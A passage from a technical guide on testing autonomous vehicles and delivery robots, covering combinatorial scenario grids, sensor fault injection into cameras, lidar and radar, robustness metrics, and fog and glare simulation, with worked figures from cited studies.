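The detectors failed when compound weather was combined with an obstruction, but the weather was only part of the cause. The ambulance alone was enough to cause a failure on a clear day, and night, rain and fog delayed recognition by only about another two metres. The altered sign also caused a failure in full daylight, although fog and low sun cut the confidence much further. The tree scenario missed the threshold narrowly, so weather may have made the difference there. Comparing it with the same tree in clear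 weather would show whether it did.

Vassilev and colleagues ran the full grid, so an analyst could use their data to answer such questions for the first 972 scenarios. For each failure, the analyst could look up the scenarios with one condition removed and find the smallest set of conditions that still makes the detectors fail. The team instead used the grid to rank the weather factors and found that fog and a low sun degraded detection the most.

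Vassilev and colleagues list the explosion of combinations in the full grid as a basic limitation, because it prevented them from adding factors or using finer levels. A pairwise suite for their first experiment would need between 12 and 19 tests. It would need at least 12 because there are 12 ways to pair a three-level factor with the four obstructions, and at most 19 because Colbourn and colleagues list a 19-test array that could handle six factors with four levels each. Such a suite would probably have revealed the problem with the ambulance, which caused trouble in every kind of weather shown above. But it would not have isolated the effect of fog well, since other conditions change from one test to the next. Engineers who use a covering array therefore have to follow up each failure with extra runs, in which they change one factor at a time.

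The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors' average confidence was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Two real drives are too few to validate a simulator, but they show that a real obstruction can also cause this failure.

### Choosing levels, weights and pass criteria

Severity levels work best in physical units. A simulator setting of "67 per cent fog" has no obvious counterpart on a road, whereas anyone can check a visibility of 50 metres. Engineers should set the levels where the robot's behaviour ought to change. If the delivery robot's ODD allows rain of up to 8 millimetres per hour, sensible levels are 0, 4, 8 and 10, with 10 just outside the ODD. When the robot passes at one level and fails at the next, engineers can add a level between them to narrow down the limit.

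A team can use weights to decide which conditions to repeat more often. A simple weight multiplies exposure, the share of operating hours in which the condition is present, by a score for the harm that a failure would probably cause. Suppose that mud covers the delivery robot's lens in one hour in 100 and usually just makes it stop on the pavement, for a harm score of 1. Late camera images occur in one hour in 10,000 but could send the robot into the path of a car, for a score of 1,000. The weights are 0.01 and 0.1, so the rarer condition deserves ten times as much attention. The harm scores are judgements, so the team should check whether its ranking changes if they are wrong by a factor of ten. In this example, lowering the score for late images to 100 would make the two weights equal.

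Weights are less suitable for adding up results. A robot with a weighted pass rate of 99 per cent may still have rolled into traffic in one test. Failures of that kind need a separate rule that a high average cannot override.

The pass criterion has to fit the condition too. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance *d* in metres from the speed *s* in km/h, the reaction time *r* in seconds and the friction coefficient *f* between tyre and road:

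*d* = *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*)

With a reaction time of one second, a car at 48 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). The team applied the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres to every simulated scenario, including those with heavy rain. This kept the scenarios comparable, but a detector that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would have passed without leaving the car enough room to stop, so some of the passes in rain may not be justified.

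Recognition also has to last. In the tree scenario, the average confidence rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then fell back. A planner that reacted to each change might start braking and then release the brakes. The study's rule that confidence has to stay above the threshold excludes such brief recognition. Engineers can apply the same idea to a complete robot by requiring it to finish the manoeuvre safely.

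### Why test rare conditions on purpose

A team with five prototypes that each run for eight hours a day collects 40 operating hours a day. If a condition is present in one operating hour in 10,000, the team will meet it for about one hour every 250 days and would need more than 20 years to gather 30 hours of it. If the hours were independent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 hours without meeting the condition. Even when the condition does occur, a pedestrian might not step in front of the robot during that hour. On a closed track or in a simulator, the team can create the condition, add a pedestrian and repeat the test all week.

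Repeatable tests, like replayed recordings, allow a fair comparison of software versions. If version 12 stops in time and version 13 doesn't, in the same simulated scene with the same random numbers, only the software has changed. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues used simulation in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance* because they considered repeatable physical experiments in rain and dust too impractical and expensive. Developers can also rerun a structured suite after every update, such as the one that preceded the MK30 crashes.

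The benefits depend on developers not tailoring their systems to the tests. Carruth and colleagues warn that standardised scenarios, such as those of the car-safety programme Euro NCAP and UN Regulation 157, encourage this. It is especially easy with learned perception. An engineer who adds images of a failed test to the training data may fix that one scene without fixing the general weakness, and the improved score will look the same whether or not the weakness remains.

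Hidden or randomised tests make this harder. The tester can publish the factors but draw the values afterwards, and save the random numbers so that a disputed test can be rerun exactly. Covering arrays suit this approach because, as Colbourn and colleagues point out, swapping the levels within any factor leaves an array with the same properties. A tester can therefore shuffle what "level 1" and "level 2" stand for and get a new suite that still covers every pair. Hidden tests lose their value with use, because developers learn something about them from each result, so testers must keep replacing them. Automated searches for new failures can supply some of the replacements.

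Arbitrary levels are a harder problem to fix. According to the tables of Colbourn and colleagues, a team that divides each of its ten factors into two levels instead of four needs only six tests to reach 100 per cent pairwise coverage. The suite gets the same score as before with a quarter of the tests and half the levels. Blended scores are even easier to misread. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures the coverage of simulated driving tests, combines the coverage of single values with that of pairs. If the formula gave equal weight to both, four tests could score 62.5 per cent on ten four-level factors by using each level once, while covering only 25 per cent of the pairs. A coverage percentage is close to meaningless without its list of levels, so it helps to publish the levels and the separate figures, although engineers still have to choose the levels themselves.

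Staged conditions are also too clean. CARLA's weather effects are simplified, as Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge, and its cameras produce sharp images at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. A structured suite may still give a valid comparison between two versions if the artificial rain affects both in a similar way. That is plausible for a small software change, but much less plausible when the new version uses a different sensor or a detector trained on images from the same simulator.

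Structured suites seem well worth having, mostly because engineers can learn from the failures. If a detector misses a half-hidden sign on a clear simulated day, engineers have a specific problem to investigate, even if the simulator turns out to be at fault. A pass is weaker evidence because it applies only to the chosen levels and to conditions as clean as the staged ones.

### What public programmes require

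Public programmes for cars require few tests in degraded conditions. UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. Its track tests include a car that cuts in and a stationary obstacle that comes into view when the vehicle ahead changes lane. The testing body chooses the exact parameters, which makes it harder to design a system just to pass the tests, but the tests take place in conditions that allow the system to switch on. For poor visibility, the regulation requires a strategy by which the system detects that its sensing range has shrunk and responds, for example by slowing down, handing control back to the driver or not switching on.

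The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, and relies heavily on the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer declares. If a shuttle's ODD includes heavy rain, the shuttle has to cope with it; otherwise, it has to recognise that it is leaving its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as standing at the roadside. A broader regulation on automated driving, from the UN forum behind Regulation 157, was due for a vote in June 2026. It combines tests with audits of the manufacturer's safety case.

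Euro NCAP gives new cars star ratings, which have no legal force. Its tests of automatic emergency braking include pedestrians at night and a child who runs out from behind parked cars. But before the 2026 revision, its protocols required a dry track, no falling rain or snow, visibility of more than a kilometre and no driving towards the sun in direct sunlight. A car could therefore earn five stars without any braking tests in rain, fog or glare.

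## Sensor failure: injecting faults into cameras, lidar and radar

To test how a robot handles a frozen camera or a lidar that has slipped on its mounting, engineers first have to produce the fault. The cheapest way is to alter the data after it leaves the sensor, either in a recording or inside a simulator. Engineers can also attach something over a real sensor and drive the vehicle.

### A catalogue of faults

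Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by root cause. They also provide a free toolkit of 94 routines, each of which alters recorded sensor data to imitate a fault:

| Category | Example | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser that shortens a lidar's range | 15 | 8 | 3 |
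| Environmental | Mud on the sensor's window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | A sensor knocked out of alignment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost data packets or late timestamps | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | A cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

The software category covers only programs inside the sensor, so a detector that mislabels a clear image is excluded. The environmental category includes rain and mud, though Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that these are, strictly speaking, triggering conditions rather than faults.

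Most routines have four severity levels, from mild to extreme, but those for faults that are either present or absent, such as a crashed driver program, have none. The toolkit applies each fault in a burst, a run of consecutive frames, and can make a gradual fault such as an ageing laser worsen from mild to extreme. It leaves some frames unaltered at the start and end of the recording. It labels every altered frame with the fault, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. An engineer can use these labels to calculate a detector's accuracy on the faulty frames alone, or to count how many frames pass before a monitoring program detects the fault.

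### From a loose bracket to a misplaced pedestrian

Suppose vibration loosens the bracket of a car's lidar and the sensor turns two degrees to the left. The lidar still measures every distance correctly, but the car's software converts the measurements into positions using the old mounting angle. The sideways error at distance *r* for an angle *θ* is *r* tan *θ*, so a pedestrian 30 metres ahead appears 1.05 metres to one side.

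The toolkit simulates a bent lidar bracket by rotating the entire point cloud. It keeps the rotation constant throughout the burst because the bracket would stay bent.

The perception error occurs when the software combines the lidar points with the camera image, even though neither sensor has reported a problem. The pedestrian's lidar points now land on the wall beside her in the image, and the pixels that show her may be assigned the wall's distance. Alternatively, the software uses the lidar position and places her a metre from where she stands, which is enough to put someone on the pavement who is actually in the road.

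Possenti and colleagues illustrate one fault from each category on a single frame per sensor, but do not measure any detector's performance. They also haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so a "severe" crack may do far more or less harm than a "severe" misalignment. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. That is reasonable for an illustration, but doing the same in a test would exaggerate the damage.

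The toolkit also applies at most one fault to each frame. Its only ready-made combinations are nine synergistic routines, so a team that wants to test every pair of faults would have to extend it.

### Measuring what is left

Once a detector has run on clean and corrupted data, engineers usually condense the results into one of two figures. Let *A*₀ be its accuracy on clean data and *A*₁ to *A*ₛ its accuracy at *S* severity levels:

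performance kept = (*A*₁ + … + *A*ₛ) ÷ (*S* × *A*₀)

mean error = [(1 − *A*₁) + … + (1 − *A*ₛ)] ÷ *S*

Here are both figures for two imaginary detectors on the pavement delivery robot, with increasing amounts of mud on the lens:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean lens | 90% | 70% |
| Mild | 85% | 68% |
| Moderate | 75% | 62% |
| Severe | 55% | 54% |
| Extreme | 25% | 40% |
| Performance kept | 67% | 80% |
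| Mean error | 40% | 44% |

Detector B keeps a larger share of its performance, but mainly because it performed worse to begin with. Detector A finds more people at every level except the extreme one. Engineers who publish only the share of performance retained can make a mediocre detector look robust.

Both figures also hide sudden drops in performance. A detector that scored 80% at the first three levels and zero at the fourth would have the same mean error as Detector A. The average gives mild and extreme mud equal weight, although the robot may meet one far more often than the other. The full row of scores is more useful than either summary and takes up little space.

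### When the lidar goes dark

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, studied detectors that work on a bird's-eye view. These project camera and lidar data onto a shared map of the surroundings, seen from above, and look for objects there. The team scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding real objects without reporting false ones. They also built their own add-on, Grace-BEV, for detectors of this type. Some of the scores:

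| Detector | Clean data | Four lidar beams | Lidar view cut to 120° | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 41.2 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, trained with sensor dropout | 56.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 54.3 | 49.9 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

The standard BEVFusion-MIT detector kept 84 per cent of its score without cameras but none of it without lidar. The cameras were still working in the test without lidar, and another detector, DETR3D, scored 34.3 using cameras alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to training, in which the detector came to depend on the lidar's precise distances. They also say that the software merges both sensors' data before it looks for objects, so bad lidar data can overwhelm good camera data.

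Grace-BEV keeps two versions of the camera's contribution to the map, one positioned with the lidar's help and one without. A small network looks at the lidar data and chooses a number *α* between 0 and 1. The software then mixes the versions:

camera map = *α* × (version with lidar) + (1 − *α*) × (version without lidar)

A second network adjusts how much each part of the camera and lidar maps counts in the final result. The weight on the lidar-guided version, *α*, averaged 0.81 on clean data and fell to about 0.49 with the lidar switched off. Since *α* stayed near one half even with no lidar data, it is not a measure of the lidar's health.

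With the lidar off, the complete Grace-BEV system scored 32.8, about the same as the 32.6 scored by the camera-only detector that the team had trained as a first step. It seems fair to require, as a minimum, that a system with several sensors perform no worse after losing one than a system that never had it. The standard BEVFusion-MIT detector falls well short of that minimum.

### Training with missing sensors

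Much of Grace-BEV's improvement comes from *sensor dropout*, in which engineers randomly remove a sensor during training so that the network can't rely on it. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar from a quarter of the examples and the cameras from another quarter.

Dropout alone worked badly. It raised the BEVFusion-MIT score without lidar from 0 to 12.1, but lowered every other score in the table, including the one on clean data. Grace-BEV did much better when the team trained the camera pathway first, then the two small networks, and finally the whole system. When they trained everything together from the start, it scored only 4.8 without lidar. The basic design also matters. CMT, a detector that merges its sensors' data differently, scored 37.8 without lidar after training with the same dropout rates.

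The benefit also depends on which sensors are removed in training, since training with one failure did little to prepare the system for the other. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the cameras, in half of the training examples, the system scored 5.2 without lidar. When they removed only the lidar, it scored 34.8 without cameras, well below the ordinary detector's 56.2.

The blackout tests are fairly easy in one respect, because Grace-BEV had trained on the same two failures, empty lidar data and black images. It had not trained with individual beams or part of the view removed, so the rise from 20.2 to 41.1 with a narrowed lidar view is better evidence of general robustness. MEFormer still did better in every lidar failure, but it has about twice as many adjustable weights.

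### Accuracy and safe behaviour

The danger caused by a fall in detection accuracy depends on which objects the car misses and how its planner responds. A car may miss ten parked cars across the street and still drive perfectly well, but it may kill a single pedestrian it overlooks. When detections become patchy, the planner might slow down or carry on at full speed. Average precision doesn't measure that response, which only a closed-loop test can show.

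Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested driving with degraded sensors in the CARLA simulator for *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. In end-to-end driving, one trained system turns sensor data into the car's path. Degradation is asymmetric when it affects one sensor more than another, or only part of a sensor's view, as a drop of water on a lens does. The usual remedy of ignoring the whole camera would also discard the clean part of the image.

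Their system, VG-SAF, estimates an unreliability value *V* for each small area of the camera and lidar data, and multiplies the data there by exp(−*ηV*), where *η* is a learned positive number. With *η* = 1, an area with *V* = 0 keeps its full weight and an area with *V* = 2 keeps 14 per cent. To train the system to make these estimates, the team damaged clean data and recorded how badly they had damaged each pixel. A separate step shifts weight from the less reliable sensor to the more reliable one.

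The test covered 36 routes, each with faults that lasted for the whole drive. The main result is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. TransFuser, an established system without the reliability estimates, served as a comparison:

| Corrupted sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF | VG-SAF route completion | VG-SAF infraction score |
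|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 | 42.6 | 91.2% | 0.51 |
| Lidar | 36.4 | 44.9 | 92.5% | 0.53 |
| Both | 24.5 | 38.2 | 86.8% | 0.47 |

VG-SAF did better each time. The scores are averages of only three runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 8 points, so the evidence is strongest when both sensors were corrupted. Tao and colleagues drew the test faults from the same thirteen types they had used in training, though on new routes and sometimes at higher severities.

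The infraction scores are more worrying. With one damaged sensor, the best system completed more than 90 per cent of its route, but infractions reduced its score by about half. A camera-only system kept driving with a badly corrupted camera, completing 73 per cent of its route on average with an infraction score of 0.25.

The driving score rewards this. The camera-only system scored 18.4, whereas a car that stopped safely after a tenth of the route, with no infractions, would score 10. Tuning a car to this score would train it not to stop. Tests of degraded robots need a separate measure for safe stopping.

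### Injecting faults into whole driving systems

Possenti and colleagues describe several tools for injecting faults into complete driving systems. One of them, AVFI (2018), runs in CARLA and can corrupt camera or lidar data, the neural networks, or the hardware and software that run them. Engineers can use such a tool to find out whether a fault leads to a crash or a later part of the system corrects it.

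The difficulty is choosing when to inject a fault. A half-second camera delay makes no difference on an empty road. A ten-minute drive at ten frames per second has 6,000 frames at which a fault could begin. With 41 camera faults at four severities, there are nearly a million possible runs, and most would be uneventful.

DriveFI, published in 2019, was an early answer to this problem. It uses a probabilistic model to pick the faults most likely to affect safety, and its developers applied it to industry-grade driving software. Both tools are now mainly of historical interest, but choosing faults by their likely consequences is still a good idea.

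FADE (2025) tests perception systems that combine camera and lidar. It distinguishes damage inside a sensor from outside influences, and can inject several faults caused by the same environmental condition. This is more realistic than choosing the camera and lidar faults independently, as Tao and colleagues did in runs where both sensors were corrupted.

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University took another approach with ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). It feeds abnormal values through the interfaces that a robot's programs use to exchange data, rather than imitating a dirty lens. These values include an infinite distance, a negative size, and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero.

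Such values can arise from ordinary sensor faults. Suppose the delivery robot averages the distances of all lidar echoes from straight ahead. If mud blocks that part of the sensor, there are no echoes, so the program divides zero by zero and passes on NaN. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, so the next program has the rule "brake if the distance is less than 1.05 metres". A less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is always false, so the robot never brakes. The seemingly equivalent rule "keep moving only if the distance is greater than 1.05 metres" would stop the robot, because that comparison is also false.

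A value that breaks one program may never reach it in practice, because an earlier program filters it out. RIOT (Robustness Inside-Out Testing), also from Carnegie Mellon, therefore starts from a component inside the system and works outwards to see whether the complete robot can fail in the same way. Both tools find programming errors, which are usually much easier to fix than poor detection. Neither can measure how well a detector recognises people through mud.

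### Sensors that wear out

Most injected faults start suddenly, but sensors also deteriorate over years from stone chips, tree sap and cheap repairs. The average vehicle on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), written for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, examines how such wear affects driver-assistance systems.

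The researchers, at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, first made many samples of simulated wear and tested them with static targets. They then prepared the most damaging materials at low, medium and high severity. Sandblasted plastic simulated a scratched and pitted surface, and silicone sealant simulated tree sap. Next, they fitted a car with cameras, radars and lidars and drove it behind or towards a target car, using precise satellite positioning to check the measurements.

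Shellac impaired the tested camera the most. At all three severities, it stopped the camera from identifying the target car in three of the four manoeuvres. Most other materials left the camera's maximum range unchanged. Across the sensors as a whole, road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the range and the number of echoes.

Some measurements improved. One short-range radar located the target car more accurately as the body filler in front of the radar got thicker. Stowe and colleagues suggest that in such cases the material filtered out weak signals and left only the strongest ones from the target. Losing the weak signals did no harm on the nearly empty track, but on a busy street a weak echo might come from a pedestrian.

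Finally, the team covered the radars of three production cars and drove each at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) towards a soft dummy car. They left the cameras clear. Two of the cars gave a collision warning and braked under every material. These are the results for the third:

| Material over the radar | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop | Worked | Failed | Failed |
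| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
| Body filler with mesh | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Failed |

Steel-reinforced epoxy was the worst material, since even the thinnest layer disabled the system. Warning and braking either both worked fully or both failed. Testing the radar alone would not have predicted these failures, because the same materials did not affect the other two cars.

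Those two cars may have coped because their radars still worked, or because their cameras took over. All three cars combined camera and radar data for these functions. Only one of the two showed system errors during the tests. If the other was relying on its camera, its driver had lost the backup without knowing it. Repeating the runs with the camera covered as well would help settle which explanation is right.

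Several manufacturers told the researchers that their systems switch off when a self-check detects degraded performance, because the driver remains responsible. That is defensible if the driver is attentive and the car has a clear warning light. A driverless robot that switches off its emergency braking needs a fallback, such as stopping.

### Silent and intermittent faults

A *silent* fault produces no error message. To imitate one, Possenti and colleagues have the toolkit repeat the last good image for a camera, or send empty data for lidar and radar. Empty data is fairly easy to spot, but a frozen image of a clear pavement looks normal.

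Late data looks just as plausible. At its highest severity, the toolkit delays data by eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds for a camera at ten frames per second and two seconds for the radar at four. A car at 48 km/h covers 27 metres in two seconds, slightly more than its stopping distance on a dry road. Software can catch the delay by checking the timestamps, unless the fault also stamps old data with the current time. A good test suite includes delays with the original timestamps and delays with false ones.

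An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, so a monitor that requires several consecutive failures can miss it. Suppose the delivery robot raises an alarm only after five bad images in a row, to avoid stopping for every brief glitch. A loose cable that repeatedly ruins four images and lets one through would never trigger the alarm, although the robot would lose 80 per cent of its images. Testers should therefore vary the length of the bursts and the gaps between them, particularly bursts just too short to trigger the alarm.

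### When one cause affects every sensor

Designers fit several sensors in the hope that they won't all fail at once. If a camera and a lidar are each unusable for one hour in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both are unusable for one hour in a million. But if 5 per cent of each sensor's unusable hours come from a *common-cause failure*, which disables both sensors, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both are unusable for about one hour in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

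Combining sensors works well when one sensor has a problem the others don't share. For example, radar can still measure distance when a camera is facing the sun. Possenti and colleagues argue that software, calibration and synergistic faults are harder to compensate for this way. Software faults can corrupt or delay data before the system compares sensor readings. Calibration faults shift positions while every sensor appears to work normally, and synergistic faults can look like ordinary clutter.

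This is also a reason to use sensors that work on different principles, such as the lidar and squat switches on Amazon's older drone. A second lidar on the MK30 might have registered the same false landing as the first.

A test can easily miss a single fault that affects two sensors in the same way. Zhang and colleagues rotated the camera and lidar relative to each other by up to five degrees, which a program that compares the two sensors' data could detect. But if both sensors are on the same bracket and it bends, they turn together. Their data still match, so the program detects no fault, even though both sensors can place a pedestrian a metre from where she really is. To test for this, engineers have to apply the same rotation to both sensors' data and check the result against a reference that doesn't depend on the bracket, such as the car's direction of travel.

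## Severe weather and glare

Weather can impair several sensors at once. Fog dims both camera images and lidar echoes, and wet snow can cover every sensor on a vehicle's roof. Engineers can't schedule severe weather, so most tests simulate it by altering camera images or lidar data, or by spraying water from a nozzle. How realistic the simulation needs to be depends on how real weather affects light.

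### How fog hides a pedestrian

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the share left after *R* metres is

share left = exp(−*αR*)

where *α*, the extinction coefficient, is larger in thicker fog. Meteorologists usually give the visibility instead, or more exactly the *meteorological optical range*, the distance *V* at which only 5 per cent is left. Setting exp(−*αV*) to 0.05 gives *α* = ln 20 ÷ *V*, or about 3 ÷ *V*. A visibility of 50 metres therefore means a coefficient of 0.06 per metre.

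A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on its way to the target and back. In fog with an attenuation coefficient of 0.06 per metre, the lidar receives exp(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = exp(−6), or about 0.25 per cent, of the energy it would receive in clear air from a target 50 metres away. At 25 metres the figure is 5 per cent. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) applied this formula to drives in the CARLA simulator, and at this fog density the simulated lidar detected almost nothing beyond 36 metres. Droplets also scatter some of the pulse straight back. If that echo is stronger than the one from the real object, the lidar registers a point in mid-air.

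Light from a pedestrian crosses the fog only once on its way to a camera, but the fog also scatters daylight into the lens. With *t* as the share of light left, the brightness in the image is

image brightness = *t* × object brightness + (1 − *t*) × fog brightness

Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 10, the wall behind it 30 and the fog 100. At 50 metres *t*, the fraction of light that gets through the fog, is 0.05, so the coat appears at 95.5 and the wall at 96.5. The fog cuts the difference from 20 to 1, which ordinary sensor noise can hide.

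### Snow, spray and a wet sensor cover

A snowflake close to a lidar sensor can return a stronger echo than a car farther away. For example, a beam that is 15 millimetres wide at a distance of 5 metres might hit a flake 5 millimetres across, which covers a ninth of the beam. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so a car that fills the beam at 50 metres returns a hundredth as much light as it would at 5 metres. If the flake and the car reflect equally well, the flake's echo is more than ten times stronger than the car's. Lidar software that keeps only the strongest echo will register the flake and miss the car.

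Software can remove many of these false points because they are isolated and vanish by the next scan. Spray behind a lorry is harder to remove because it forms a dense cloud that moves with the traffic, as a vehicle would. A strict filter may also delete real objects that return few points, such as a thin pole.

Water or ice on the sensor cover stays there from one scan to the next. A drop bends light like a small lens and smears the same part of every image, while ice scatters light across the whole view. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) complain in *S2R-Bench* that simulated snow usually leaves out wet or frozen sensors and cars with snow on them. A test with falling snow but a clean, dry lens may therefore miss the worse problem of water or ice on the sensor.

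Snow covers lane markings, and a wet road can reflect the sun so strongly that the camera can't see the markings. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) distinguishes this reflected glare from sunlight that hits the camera directly. A robot that follows lane markings then has to rely on kerbs, other traffic or a map. As in rain, the pass criterion also has to allow for a longer stopping distance.

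### Why glare is hard for a camera

Low sun saturates pixels because each can hold only a limited electric charge. A shorter exposure saves the bright areas but leaves the dark ones too faint to rise above the noise. The ratio between the brightest and darkest things a camera can record in one image is its *dynamic range*, which engineers usually state in decibels:

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(brightest ÷ darkest)

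The disc of a low sun might have a luminance of roughly 100 million candelas per square metre, and a pedestrian in the shade roughly 100. That is a ratio of a million to one, or 120 decibels. A camera that stores each brightness as an ordinary 12-bit number has 4,096 levels and covers at most 72 decibels. Many car cameras cover a wider range by combining long and short exposures.

A wide dynamic range doesn't prevent *flare*, which is light that scatters or reflects inside the lens and lands in the wrong part of the image. If the pixels showing the pedestrian receive one hundred-thousandth of the sun's brightness, they gain 1,000 units, ten times the pedestrian's own 100. Without flare, pavement with a luminance of 200 is twice as bright as the pedestrian. If flare adds 1,000 units to both, the figures become 1,200 and 1,100, a difference of 9 per cent. Flare can also form bright blobs that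 software may mistake for objects, according to *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024).

### Staging and measuring glare

Low sun costs nothing to use, and testers can calculate when it will line up with a particular road and put a dummy on that line. The sun moves across the sky by one degree about every four minutes, so they have time for only a few comparable runs. They should record the sun's height and direction for each run, along with the state of the lens, because a dusty lens produces much more flare.

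Glare from oncoming headlights is easy to repeat. A parked car with its main beams on, at a fixed distance and angle, gives the same glare all night, and a light meter beside the camera measures how much light reaches it. Testers can add reflections by wetting the road with a hose or a rain rig. *LIBRE* (2020), a collection of lidar recordings, includes reflections from a wet floor because its strong-light test took place in a weather chamber immediately after its rain test.

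The main image-quality standard for car cameras is IEEE 2020-2024, which IEEE (2025) published in March 2025. It covers many factors, including flare, dynamic range, flicker and noise. It bases dynamic range on the contrast-to-noise ratio, according to Image Engineering, which sells test equipment for the standard. This makes sense for robots because a pedestrian has to stand out from the background by more than the noise. The standard helps carmakers compare cameras from different suppliers, but a detector can still miss people in a good image.

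Results from one camera may not carry over to another. Esfahani (2021) points out in *Robust Glare Detection* that glare looks different depending on the camera, its shutter speed and its exposure. A filter that adds the same sunburst to every image therefore doesn't capture this variation. Testers should also evaluate tasks other than object detection. In *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024) evaluated glare-reduction methods on tracking, depth estimation and lane detection as well as object detection.

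### Adding fog to images and lidar data

Image filters are cheap and can apply several strengths of fog to exactly the same scene. Panwar and colleagues did this with their simulated drives. Their filter uses the fog equation above, with the distance of every pixel taken from the simulator, so distant cars fade more than near ones. They then tested the object detector YOLOv8 on 7,188 images at each fog density. The scores are mean average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

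| Detector | Clear | Visibility 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 0.692 | 0.561 | 0.459 | 0.272 |
| Same detector, after software removed haze from the images | – | 0.627 | 0.557 | 0.438 |
| Trained on fog of the same density | – | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.647 |

In the thickest fog, the ordinary detector kept 39 per cent of its clear-weather score. Training on fog recovered nearly all of the loss, and in moderate fog the retrained detector scored slightly higher than the ordinary one had in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that the fog hid background clutter while the labelled vehicles, all within 100 metres, remained visible. The result is encouraging, but the fog was uniform and identical in training and testing. The dataset also has no labels for pedestrians or cyclists, who are smaller than cars and probably harder to find in fog.

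In the table of haze-removal results, the method with the best detection scores dates from 2009 and produces unnatural images with strong contrast. A modern neural network that the team had trained on the same kind of fog restored the images far more faithfully, but its detection scores were no better. Engineers who chose the software by comparing its images with clear ones would have picked the network without any gain in safety.

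For lidar, Panwar and colleagues used the simulator from *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021). The simulator weakens each echo according to its distance, and replaces it with a nearer false point when the echo from the fog would be stronger. Training on a mixture of fog densities usually worked better than training on a single density. With the same total number of scenes, one lidar detector scored 0.783 in thick fog after mixed training and 0.764 after training on thick fog alone. The difference is small, so it is weak evidence, particularly since the team picked the best version of each detector by its score on the test data.

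They also tried adding radar to a detector that used cameras and lidar. They left the radar data unaltered because fog barely affects it. The score rose by roughly 0.01 at every fog density, with the smallest gain in the thickest fog, where radar should help most. The radar covered only the front of the car, where fewer than half of the labelled vehicles were, so this is a weak test of radar's value.

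Other teams train a neural network to generate the weather effects. *WeatherGen* (2025) replaced 256 of 3,469 clear lidar frames in a training set with generated ones, then tested a detector trained on the mixed set in real fog, rain and snow. According to the paper, collecting a thousand real frames in bad weather can take years, and the generated snow resembled real snow data more closely than a conventional simulation did. A generator can learn effects that no one has written an equation for, but it may also reproduce the peculiarities of the few real scans it learned from.

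### Fog chambers

In a fog chamber, real sensors can be tested in real fog. One of the best-known chambers is in Clermont-Ferrand, France, where the research centre CEREMA can produce fog of a chosen visibility. It is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high, according to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), and can produce fog with average droplet diameters of 2 or 6 micrometres. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes an instrument there that measures visibility once a second, from 5 to 1,000 metres. For *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019), researchers used several lidars to record a car, a tyre, a traffic sign and dummies of a man, a woman and a child as the fog changed.

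A 30-metre chamber is too short to test a target at 50 metres, but thicker fog can partly make up for this. The loss depends on *α* multiplied by distance, so a dummy at 25 metres with a visibility of 25 metres returns exp(−6) of its clear-air energy, the same fraction as one at 50 metres with a visibility of 50 metres. The closer dummy is still easier to detect, because it appears twice as tall and its echo would be four times as strong in clear air. Testers have to correct for both differences to predict the range on a road.

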